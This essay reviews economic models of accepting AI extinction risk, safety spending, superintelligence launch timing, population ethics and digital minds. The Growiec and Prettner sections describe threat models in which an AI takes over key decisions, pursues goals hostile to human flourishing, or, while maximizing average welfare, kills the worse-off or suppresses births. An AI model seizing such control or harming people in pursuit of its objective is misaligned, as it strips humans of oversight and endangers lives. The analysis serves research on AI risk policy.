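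With η at or below 1, any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1 anyway. However, the evidence for η comes from choices about ordinary incomes, such as how much people save or work. The answers in the table depend on whether utility has a ceiling for people a hundred times richer than anyone today, and we can infer little about that from such choices.

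### Longer lives and more people

When η is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than infinite consumption does, because consumption can raise the utility of each year only up to a ceiling, while longer lives add more years. At a discount rate of 2%, a constant level of utility is worth 50 present years. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, which raises that value to 67 years. This justifies a risk of extinction of up to 25% even if nobody becomes any richer.

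Much of this gain comes from a larger population, because births stay the same while deaths fall. Jones also considers a population of constant size, in which the same number of people are born every year and live for a fixed time. If AI doubled their lifespan, a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. But twice as many people would then be alive at any time. If births halved as lifespans doubled, the number of people alive and their total utility each year would not change, so a planner who adds up utility year by year would accept no risk in exchange for longer lives. Someone who thinks death is bad for the person who dies, beyond the loss of years that someone else could have lived, needs a different welfare function.

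δ matters again in this second model, because growth now takes time. Suppose the planner becomes more patient and the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, the acceptable risk at η = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner, whereas extinction would cost them everything that comes after.

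If AI also halves mortality, greater patience has the opposite effect. The discount rate becomes 0.05% with AI and stays at 0.55% without it, so a constant level of utility is worth 2,000 present years with AI, compared with 182 without it. The acceptable risk of extinction rises to 91%. A planner who cares a great deal about the far future would then accept very likely extinction in exchange for a population that grows half a percentage point faster forever. That growth could not continue for long on one planet, so the 91% figure is better treated as a reason to distrust the formula than as a recommendation.

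Jones acknowledges that his models also leave out the option of waiting until research has made AI safer, and that they treat a one-in-ten chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would regard the chance of extinction as much worse, because a population that loses a tenth of its members can recover.

### Extinction at once or much later

In Jones's second model the danger is over as soon as people adopt AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that appear later. They begin with four events: an AI arrives that can do all economically valuable work better than people (probability p₁), it takes over the important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), or its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of extinction or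 permanent disempowerment is

p₁p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄)

If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk of extinction is 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover has a probability of 80%, and the other two probabilities are 10% each, the risk is 15%. The two risks are similar, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. A planner therefore needs all four probabilities. Growiec and Prettner offer their values only as illustrations.

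They describe several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI might not care about people. It might maximize some of the goods people need and neglect another, such as fresh water. It might treat something lethal as a good, or let the side effects of growth build up. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it. Some of these failures kill everyone at once, while others take decades or centuries.

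For each kind of danger, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk is worth accepting to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, using a range of values for η and δ. At their preferred values, η = 1.5 and δ = 3%, an immediate risk of extinction is acceptable only below 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with η = 2. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept the AI at η = 1.5.

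They also find that, at η = 1.5, certain extinction is acceptable only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This is almost the same result as the 0.28%. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after year 196 carry 0.28% of the total weight, so losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything immediately. At δ = 1%, extinction must be at least 613 years away, and at δ = 0, certain extinction is unacceptable at any date.

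Such low limits on acceptable risk depend on where utility is zero, which Growiec and Prettner place at the subsistence level of consumption. Their results fit a starting level about 47,000 times subsistence, as if an American who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. Today's utility is then so close to its ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's models. Moving the zero point so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on the zero point as much as on η.

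They also ask how much consumption people would give up to remove the danger. With logarithmic utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure is less sensitive to the zero point, and would still be about 80% with Jones's value of life. The sacrifice is smaller than it seems, because at 30% growth, people who gave up 87.5% would return to today's level of consumption within seven years.

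Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Because complete safety isn't available to buy, establishing this requires knowing how much risk an extra dollar of research removes, as well as how much people would pay to remove all of it.

### What spending on safety can buy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) adds the effect of spending to the calculation. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000, more than a year of American output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

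To find the best level of spending, let s be the share of income spent on safety and p the probability of extinction. Then

s/(1 − s) = E × p × L

E is the percentage by which p falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180. With E = 0.01 and p = 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

In the full model, Jones assumes the danger comes after ten years and the risk is 1% without any spending on safety. Research can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's income on it would remove a quarter. He sets η at 2 and discounts by 1% a year. Counting only people alive now, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of its income on safety each year for the decade. He then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of research and the value of life. The best level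 of spending averages 8.1% of income across the simulations. Spending nothing is best in a third of them, mostly those where the risk is very low or research achieves little.

These shares, from a March 2025 draft, are too high under the draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life that remains after the decade at roughly 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth only 0.4 years, a quarter of what it costs. The formula seems to measure income in decades and the value of life in years. If both are in years, the first dollar of spending prevents only about 42 cents of expected loss, so it is best to spend nothing. The 1.8% in the simpler calculation has the same problem if the spending lasts for ten years, and correcting it gives about 0.18% a year.

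With consistent units, 15.8% is the right answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%. Many researchers consider a 10% risk plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So people alive now may well have selfish reasons to spend a great deal on safety, but a 1% risk would not be enough unless research is much more effective than Jones assumes.

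Future generations enter the model as an addition to L. Jones adds one generation, as large as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. The best share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. In consistent units it rises from zero to about 5%, a substantial amount for just one extra generation. The demandingness problem arises again if we count 33,000 future generations in the same way, as many as would fit into Ord's million years, because the share is then about 89% for a risk of only 1%.

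### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom's comparison of 40 remaining years of life with 1,400, which counts only people alive now, put the acceptable risk of an immediate launch at 97%. In general, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life. Launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

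Discounting lowers this limit substantially, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At δ = 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. If quality of life is equal, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Curvature has a smaller effect. Bostrom applies it to the length of life instead of consumption, using a value of 0.26 from health economics. If the two lifespans were certain, this would lower the undiscounted limit only to about 93%.

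People could also wait while research makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk of a fatal launch falls continuously at a rate r. Each year of waiting lowers that risk, but some of the people who would have benefited die in the meantime. With equal quality before and after, Bostrom's formulas imply that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + r)

A higher δ lowers this limit, so people should wait longer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years at δ = 3%.

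The best delay before launch is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and δ is zero. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once, because people would die faster than the danger falls. If it removes 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it removes 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is gone quickly.

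Discounting can also shorten the delay if life after the launch is much better. The next table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

In the first row, the benefit of a launch is extra centuries of life, which impatient people don't value much. In the other rows, life improves as soon as the launch succeeds, and impatient people dislike waiting for that. In this example, discounting starts to shorten the delay once life after the launch is about a quarter better. Still larger improvements make little difference, since even an unlimited gain in quality would leave a delay of about 3.6 years at δ = 3%.

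The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a fatal launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. The best date would be much later if life beyond about 70 added little to a person's welfare, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose their normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view because people's reluctance to live past 70 may reflect poor health, which superintelligence could cure.

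His more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system is available for testing. Under that assumption, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

### Adding the people who come later

The obvious objection is that nearly everyone who stands to lose from extinction has not been born. Bostrom does not deny that these people matter, and he describes his paper as one of several ways of looking at the problem. He says that its analysis alone supports no particular policy. He also notes that the dates he calculates may not match even the preferences of people alive now, since they may care about later generations.

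One could defend the restriction by arguing that extinction doesn't deprive people of a life if it prevents them from ever existing. But this defence doesn't cover people born before the launch, whom the model also leaves out. If the launch takes place in nine years, it could kill many children born in the meantime. A planner who counts only those alive today gives them no weight when choosing the date.

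Bostrom takes the case for very long delays from his *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted all possible future generations. For example, if humanity could last a billion years at a constant level of welfare, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. The two papers are consistent because only the later one excludes people who do not yet exist.

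To see how much this matters, take the example in which the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and life afterwards is twice as good. Suppose the population stays constant and humanity lasts a million years if it survives the launch. A planner who gives all those years equal weight should wait about 110 years, instead of 9.2. With δ = 3% the best delay is only about 14 years. Waiting also has its own dangers: if other causes carry an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year until superintelligence removes it, the delay with equal weights falls to about 38 years. (These delays are not in Bostrom's paper. They come from adding later generations to his formula, and they assume that safety research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year.)

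| Choice | Whose welfare counts | Weight on later welfare | What is best in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to run AI with 10% growth and a 1% hazard (Jones) | Everyone, now and later | Any constant δ above zero | 40 years at η = 1, 4.5 years at η = 2 |
| One-off gamble for infinite consumption, η = 2 (Jones) | Everyone, now and later | Effective rate of 2% without AI | Accept a risk of up to 7%, or 30% with longer lives |
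| The same gamble (Jones) | Everyone, now and later | Effective rate of 0.55% without AI | Accept up to 3%, or 91% with longer lives |
| One-off gamble for 30% growth, η = 1.5 (Growiec and Prettner) | Everyone, now and later | δ = 3% | Accept up to 0.28%, or 16% with Jones's value of life |
| Yearly spending against a 1% risk (Jones) | People alive now | δ = 1% | 15.8% of income, or nothing in consistent units |
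| The same spending (Jones) | People alive now and one later generation | δ = 1% | 29.5% of income, or 5% in consistent units |
| Launch now or never (Bostrom) | People alive now | Equal | Launch if the risk is below 97% |
| Launch now or never (Bostrom's formula) | People alive now | δ = 3% | Launch if the risk is below 44% |
| When to launch, with a 50% initial risk and life twice as good afterwards (Bostrom's formula) | People alive now | Equal, or δ = 3% | Wait 9.2 years, or 6.7 years |
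| The same launch, with later generations added | Everyone for a million years | Equal, or δ = 3% | Wait about 110 years, or 14 years |

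## How population size changes the weight of the future

The delay of about 110 years in the last example is based on a constant population after a successful launch. If the population grew a thousandfold instead, far more lives would be at stake. But the conditions introduced so far do not determine whether a future with more people is better. Anonymity, strong Pareto and the Pigou-Dalton condition apply to streams with one welfare figure per generation. If that figure is an average, it is the same for a generation of 8 billion people at level 5 as for one of 80 billion at level 5.

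Listing individual people instead of generations solves only part of the problem, because the conditions still apply only to lists of equal length. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, describe what remains open, using a 1984 result by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson. If a ranking is complete and continuous, and satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto among populations of the same size, it depends only on the number of people and the welfare level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. At any given size, a higher level is better, but how many extra people make up for a lower level is a separate moral choice.

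### Four ways to count people

In this section, "welfare" means a person's lifetime welfare unless otherwise noted, and a life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

- Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare.
- Average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people.
- Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed critical level c from each person's welfare before adding. The idea, as Pivato explains in *Rank additive Population Axiology*, is that a life can be worth living for the person who has it without making the world better.
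- On the person-affecting view, a future can be better only if it is better for somebody in particular. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

The table applies them to a choice between two populations that have no members in common.

| | 10 billion lives at 50 | 10 trillion lives at 0.1 | Better population |
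|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 1,000 billion | Larger |
| Average | 50 | 0.1 | Smaller |
| Critical level of 1 | 490 billion | −9 trillion | Smaller |
| Person-affecting | No score | No score | Neither |

The total view ranks the larger population as better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. More generally, it implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

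Someone who isn't a utilitarian can reach the same conclusion in three steps.

1. Start with the 10 billion people at 50 and add 9.99 trillion people at 0.04, without affecting anyone else. The new lives are worth living, so this does not seem to make things worse. Philosophers call this principle mere addition.
2. Now put everyone at 0.1. Average welfare rises from 0.09 to 0.1 and all inequality disappears, so this seems to be an improvement.
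3. If the first change is not a worsening and the second is an improvement, 10 trillion lives at 0.1 are better than 10 billion at 50.

To avoid the conclusion, a planner has to reject one of the first two steps or give up a consistent ranking. Average and critical-level utilitarianism both reject mere addition, but both have implausible implications. Under average utilitarianism, one person at welfare 51 is better than 10 billion people at 50, and adding people in torment at −40 is an improvement if everyone else is at −50.

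With a critical level of 1, 10 billion lives at −50 score −510 billion. This is far better than the score of −9 trillion for the larger population in the table, whose members all have lives worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the general form of this result the very sadistic conclusion. A critical level also leaves a milder repugnant conclusion, since any population of more than 4.9 trillion people at 1.1 scores higher than 10 billion at 50. How bad that is depends on what a life at 1.1 is like.

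The person-affecting view has a different difficulty. Suppose adding a person at any wellbeing level between 0 and 10 leaves the world equally good. Then adding a person at 3 produces a world as good as the original, and so does adding the same person at 8. The two enlarged worlds must therefore be equally good, but by strong Pareto the second is better. A defender can reply that worlds with different population sizes are incomparable rather than equally good. But Kuruc and colleagues point out that the planner then couldn't say whether history should continue or humanity should die out tomorrow.

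Comparing futures only by the welfare of people who live in both can produce a circular ranking. Suppose persons 1 and 2 have welfare 10 in future X, persons 1 and 3 have welfare 9 in Y, and in Z person 2 has welfare 11 and person 3 has 0. X beats Y because person 1 is better off in X, Y beats Z because person 3 is better off in Y, and Z beats X because person 2 is better off in Z. Bostrom's calculation about launching superintelligence avoids this circle by counting the same group in every comparison, the people alive now.

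### Does every function have a repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion is too narrow because it leaves out people the choice does not affect, such as the dead. If the definition includes them, every plausible social welfare function implies some instance of the conclusion.

To illustrate this for average utilitarianism with invented numbers, suppose 100 billion people have already lived at a welfare level of −10, and a planner can add either of the two populations in the table. Adding 10 billion people at 50 raises the average to −4.5. Adding 10 trillion at 0.1 raises it to zero, because the past lives become a very small share of the total. The larger population is now better on the average view as well.

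Spears and Budolfson infer that the repugnant conclusion gives no guidance in choosing between social welfare functions. That goes somewhat too far, because the total view implies the conclusion whatever the past was like, whereas the average view implies it only if the past was bad enough, and a planner may reasonably care about the difference. Still, their argument weakens the case for accepting other strange results just to avoid this one. In 2021, Zuber and many other economists and philosophers jointly stated that an adequate theory of population need not avoid the repugnant conclusion.

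There is also a direct argument for adding up welfare. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, start with a planner who can rank any two finite populations, described only by how many people are in each position in life. They add two conditions. First, if the planner prefers one population to another, adding the same third population to both doesn't change the preference. Second, if one population is better than another, enough copies of that advantage outweigh any disadvantage elsewhere. These conditions imply that the planner adds up a number for each person, with a zero point that comes from the ranking.

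The argument depends heavily on the condition about copies, and Rusonik and Gilboa doubt that this condition is always reasonable. It implies that raising enough people's incomes from $1,000 to $1,100 a month would make up for somebody's death. They don't claim to have shown that utilitarianism is correct. Anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable has a reason to reject the condition, which rank-discounting violates.

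### How population growth changes the discount rate

The four-factor formula multiplies each period's welfare by the number of beings alive, so it follows the total view. Growiec and Prettner use a more general version, which raises that number to a power ν between 0 and 1, to cover several views at once. At ν = 1, a period counts in proportion to its population, and at ν = 0, only average welfare at each date matters. Intermediate values give large populations some extra weight.

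Suppose the population grows at a constant rate n, so that after t years it is exp(nt) times as large as today. Its effect on the weight of year t is exp(νnt). Multiplying by the time weight exp(−δt) gives

exp(−δt) × exp(νnt) = exp(−(δ − νn)t)

The effective discount rate is therefore δ − νn, plus the extinction hazard if there is one. If average welfare is constant and this rate is positive, an endless future is worth 1/(δ − νn) present years. The table uses δ = 1%.

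| Population growth | ν = 0 | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 0.5% | 100 years | 133 years | 200 years |
| 0.9% | 100 years | 182 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 200 years | No limit |
| 2% | 100 years | No limit | No limit |

On the total view, discounting no longer keeps the total weight of the future finite if the population growth rate n stays at or above the discount rate δ. Each later year then counts at least as much as the one before. If n stays at 1% or more, a planner with δ = 1% faces infinite totals, just as a planner who does not discount at all would.

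Setting ν to 0 avoids this but violates anonymity between people. Suppose one generation has 1 billion people and another has 10 billion. If someone with welfare 9 in the larger generation swaps levels with someone with welfare 3 in the smaller, the smaller generation's average rises by ten times as much as the larger one's falls. The sum of the averages therefore rises, even though the welfare levels across both generations are the same. Average utilitarianism over everyone who ever lives does not violate anonymity in this way.

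No population can grow exponentially forever on limited resources. Suppose the population grows 2% a year until it reaches a ceiling, then stays constant. With δ = 1% and ν = 1, an endless future is worth about 530 present years if the ceiling is ten times today's population, 6,200 if it is a thousand times, and 200,000 if it is a million times. All three figures are finite, but the planner's answer depends on an estimate of the ceiling, and an error in that estimate can change the answer more than a disagreement about δ.

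With a ceiling of a thousand times today's population, growth stops after about 345 years. A year at that date counts for about 32 present years. The weight then falls by 1% a year, and after another 345 years, a year counts the same as a present year. If growth is 20% a year instead, the population reaches the same ceiling in 35 years, before discounting has had much effect, and the whole future is worth about 75,000 present years.

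Settling space would raise the ceiling, but the total would still be finite. If travel speed is constant, the volume within reach after t years grows with the cube of t, so its yearly growth rate is 3/t. That rate falls below 1% after 300 years and eventually below any positive δ.

### Rank-discounting when numbers vary

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, apply rank-discounting to individual people instead of generations and add a critical level. With everyone sorted from worst off to best off, the score is

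W = β(u₍₁₎ − u(c)) + β²(u₍₂₎ − u(c)) + β³(u₍₃₎ − u(c)) + …

Here u(c) is the utility of a life at the critical level. The weights have a finite sum no matter how many people there are, so extra lives at any given level add less and less.

Suppose that moving up one place in the order lowers a person's weight by one part in a trillion. The next table shows how much a population of equally well-off people counts.

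| People | Count as |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.95 billion |
| 1 trillion | 632 billion |
| 10 trillion | 999.95 billion |
| 100 trillion | 1,000 billion |

With the critical level at zero and utility equal to welfare, 10 billion lives at a welfare of 50 now score about 498 billion. Ten trillion lives at 0.1 score 100 billion, and adding any number of similar lives would barely raise that score. The function therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion. But it also makes the planner nearly indifferent between very large populations, because adding 90 trillion lives to 10 trillion counts for no more than adding the first 45 million or so.

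The same limit blocks the very sadistic conclusion as a general claim, though some cases of it remain. At a critical level of 1, no number of lives at 0.1 can score below −900 billion, so 100 billion lives at −50, which score about −4,900 billion, always rank lower. But 10 billion lives at −50 score only about −510 billion, so they still rank above 10 trillion lives at 0.1.

Whether an extra life is an improvement depends on who else exists. With β = 0.6, a critical level of zero, and one person at wellbeing 10, the score is 6. Adding someone at 1 lowers it to 4.2, because the person at 10 moves to second place, which carries less weight. The addition lowers the score unless the newcomer's wellbeing is at least 4, so mere addition fails even when the critical level is zero.

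Asheim and Zuber derive the function from seven axioms, and critical-level utilitarianism satisfies all but the last. The last axiom says that if one population is better than another, there is a welfare level for which some populations, as large as one likes and with everyone at that level, rank between the two. This rules out functions in which adding people can by itself raise the score without limit. The axiom is nearly the opposite of Rusonik and Gilboa's condition about copies, so the disagreement over the repugnant conclusion is largely about which of the two to accept.

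How far rank-discounting departs from the total view depends on β. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson try to calibrate β using a judgment they expect readers to share. Suppose 120 billion past people have wellbeing 1, a billion people, including a happy professor of today, have wellbeing 2, and a trillion future people have wellbeing 10. Spears and Stefánsson think that adding one more life at 2 would not make the world worse. Under rank-discounting, the addition slightly reduces the weight given to each of the trillion better-off people, so it is acceptable only if β is at least 0.999999999999777.

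At that β, 1.13 trillion lives outweigh 10 billion lives that are a hundred times as good. Under the total view, just over 1 trillion would suffice, so the two functions nearly agree. They diverge when the lives in the larger population are even worse. No number of lives with less than about 1/450 of the welfare can outweigh the 10 billion, so 10 billion lives at 50 are better than any number at 0.1. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that a defender could also cap how much one person's welfare contributes. Great gains to people who are already very well off would then count for almost nothing.

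### What each function loses if humanity dies out

Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, all at level 5. If humanity survives, either 1 trillion or 100 trillion more people will live. The table gives the value of their lives, which is the score with them minus the score without them. It leaves out the harm to people killed by the extinction. Rank-discounting uses the trillion-to-one weights from above and a critical level of zero.

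| Function | 1 trillion at 6 | 100 trillion at 6 | 1 trillion at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +6 trillion | +600 trillion | +3 trillion |
| Critical level of 4 | +2 trillion | +200 trillion | −1 trillion |
| Average of everyone who ever lives | +0.9 | +1.0 | −1.8 |
| Rank-discounted | +3.4 trillion | +5.4 trillion | +1.6 trillion |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Figures in different rows use different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are comparable. Making the future a hundred times larger makes survival a hundred times as valuable on the total and critical-level views. It raises the value of survival by about 60% under rank-discounting and about 10% under the average view. That the future might be enormous therefore gives a planner who uses either of the last two views much less reason to accept a large sacrifice now than one who uses the first two.

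On the average view, extinction is an improvement if later lives would be worse than past ones, even if they would still be worth living. On the critical-level view, it is an improvement if later lives would fall below the critical level. The person-affecting view does not count the missing lives as a loss, so its case against extinction rests on the harm to the people killed.

Kuruc and colleagues expect the total and average views to disagree less in practice, because they think life is likely to keep improving. In their model, welfare per person grows while the population shrinks. If welfare starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% a year while the population shrinks by 1% a year, average welfare across everyone who ever lives is 1.98. If the population shrinks by only 0.8% a year, the average rises to 2.63, because more people live in the later, better years. Total welfare rises too, so both views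 favour slowing the decline.

Ord argues that reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile on many views, though a 2020 study by Méjean and others found somewhat less agreement. The agreement depends on the future being good. It would not hold if an AI transition left people alive but worse off than their ancestors, because the total view might still value their survival while the average view would count it as a loss.

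### The welfare function of an AI that controls population

In one scenario that Growiec and Prettner discuss, an AI that aims at human welfare has taken over the important decisions and can redistribute consumption and choose the population size. They compare three goals the AI might have.

In their view, an AI that maximizes total welfare would bring about the repugnant conclusion, with as many people as possible living lives barely worth living. One that maximizes average welfare would keep the population small, which "could mean anything from birth control policies to outright killing". One that maximizes only the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same.

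Maximizing average welfare at each date can give an AI a reason to kill people whose welfare is below average. If half the population has a welfare of 9 and half has 3, killing the second half raises the average from 6 to 9 in every later year. An average of lifetime welfare across everyone who ever lives would still include the victims, whose shorter lives would usually contain less welfare. An AI maximizing this lifetime average would have less reason to kill, although it would still have reason to prevent births that lowered the average.

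The prediction about total welfare also depends on whether the utility function applies to total consumption or consumption per person. Growiec and Prettner's formulas use humanity's total consumption, so extra people never leave less for anyone. If utility depends on consumption per person, adding people to share the same resources leaves less for each. Asheim and Zuber solve this version for a fixed stock of resources that the planner shares equally. With a critical level of zero and η above 1, optimal consumption per person under the total view is η^(1/(η − 1)) times the neutral level, the amount at which life is just worth living. At η = 2 that is twice the neutral level, and it approaches the neutral level only as η becomes very large.

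The table applies their formulas at η = 2 to resources that could keep 2.72 trillion people at the neutral level. It treats their utility function as a measure of welfare, so welfare has an upper limit.

| Goal | Population | Consumption (neutral level = 1) | Welfare, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | As small as possible | As high as possible | Nearly 100% |
| Critical level, at twice neutral consumption | 0.68 trillion | 4 | 75% |
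| Rank-discounted, critical level of zero | 1 trillion | 2.7 | 63% |
| Total | 1.36 trillion | 2 | 50% |

A life at half the greatest possible welfare is better than one barely worth living, but it may still be much worse than the lives people have now. In Jones's model with η = 2, where an average American has utility 6 and the ceiling is 7, an AI maximizing total utility would leave everyone at 3.5, with 29% of today's average American consumption. If output then grew by 30% a year and the AI could expand the population equally fast, consumption per person would never rise, because all the growth would go to supporting more people.

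The choice of ν also affects whether such an AI is worth building. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations of acceptable risk, population enters only through the discount rate, which stands for δ − νn. Suppose δ is 3% and the population grows by 2% a year with or without the AI. Moving from average to total welfare then lowers the effective rate from 3% to 1%. With economic growth of 30% a year and logarithmic utility, their figure for the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45% to 69%. At η = 1.5 it falls from 0.28% to 0.22%, just as greater patience lowered the acceptable risk in Jones's gamble for infinite consumption.

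Growiec and Prettner conclude that an AI whose goals match human welfare in principle could still produce bad outcomes for many people, since its parameters are bound to differ from those that some of them would choose. Kuruc and colleagues recommend handling this kind of disagreement by testing a policy over a range of values for ν, for the critical level and for inequality aversion. Testing an AI's plans this way would flag a plan to kill the worse-off half of the population, which looks good at ν = 0 but terrible at ν = 1 if their lives are worth living. The test would not settle how many people there should be, because the best number depends on ν.

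## Applying equity conditions to digital minds

An AI that controls the size of the population could expand it with software instead of people. If some of that software has welfare, its welfare belongs in the lists that a social welfare function ranks. Nₜ, the number of beings whose welfare counts, could then grow much faster than any human population ever has.

### How many digital minds there might be

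Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and covered only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone will create such a mind by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100.

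Respondents were then asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The table shows how many years they thought it would take after that for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

| Humans matched | Median | Mean, without "never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
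| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. If growth followed the last two medians, capacity would quadruple every year. Under the total view, no rate of pure time preference that economists have defended comes close to offsetting such growth while it lasts.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, since most had some connection to communities such as effective altruism or AI safety. The question also assumes that digital minds arrive early, which the same group gave only a 40% chance. Some respondents doubted that anyone can add up the capacities of different minds. Capacity also differs from welfare, since a billion humans' worth of it could mean a billion good lives or a billion terrible ones. Respondents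 disagreed about whether the overall balance would be positive.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts systems that show enough of five observable traits, without asking whether they are conscious: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. One of his methods estimates how many customers will adopt each possible use, such as virtual friends, therapists and office workers. The other projects the supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share of them will run digital minds. Together they suggest a population between millions and tens of billions in the coming decades, with hundreds of millions possible by the early 2030s. For 2050, the top of the first method's 95% range is 91 billion, and an optimistic chip scenario reaches 284 billion even with only 0.1% of the computing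 power going to digital minds.

These figures depend on what Shiller counts. He counts one virtual friend per user, even if a single model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred users. He expects each friend to be active for six hours a week, so a billion of them would together be active for about as many hours as 54 million people are awake.

### More welfare from the same resources

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists nine ways in which digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, meaning that they produce more welfare than humans can from a given amount of resources. The simplest is to need fewer resources to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Another is to run faster, since a mind on fast hardware might have thousands of years of experience in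 one calendar year.

Digital minds might also have more pleasant experiences than humans. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but engineers would not need to build this asymmetry into digital minds. They could also choose the size of mind that yields the most welfare from a given amount of resources, which is probably not human size.

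Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to digital super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The utilitarian loses almost nothing, and because the economy would be so large, humans might still get more than 90% of the value they would get from having everything.

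A critic writing for the consultancy Arb Research complains in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that the original paper never explains its 90% figure. Whether the figure is right depends on the curvature of the utility function. With η = 2 and Jones's value of life, it is right once the whole economy could give every human about 14,000 times what an average American consumes today. With logarithmic utility, that multiple rises to about 10³⁷, because a ten-thousandfold cut in consumption then reduces utility by the same amount however rich people are.

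The critic also points out that the first of the nine ways, rapid reproduction, shows only that digital minds could be numerous, not that they would use resources efficiently. The critic adds that the claim that they would be cheaper to sustain lacks evidence, and that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck on it. These objections to particular items are fair, but Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the ways to work, and low cost or high speed would be enough.

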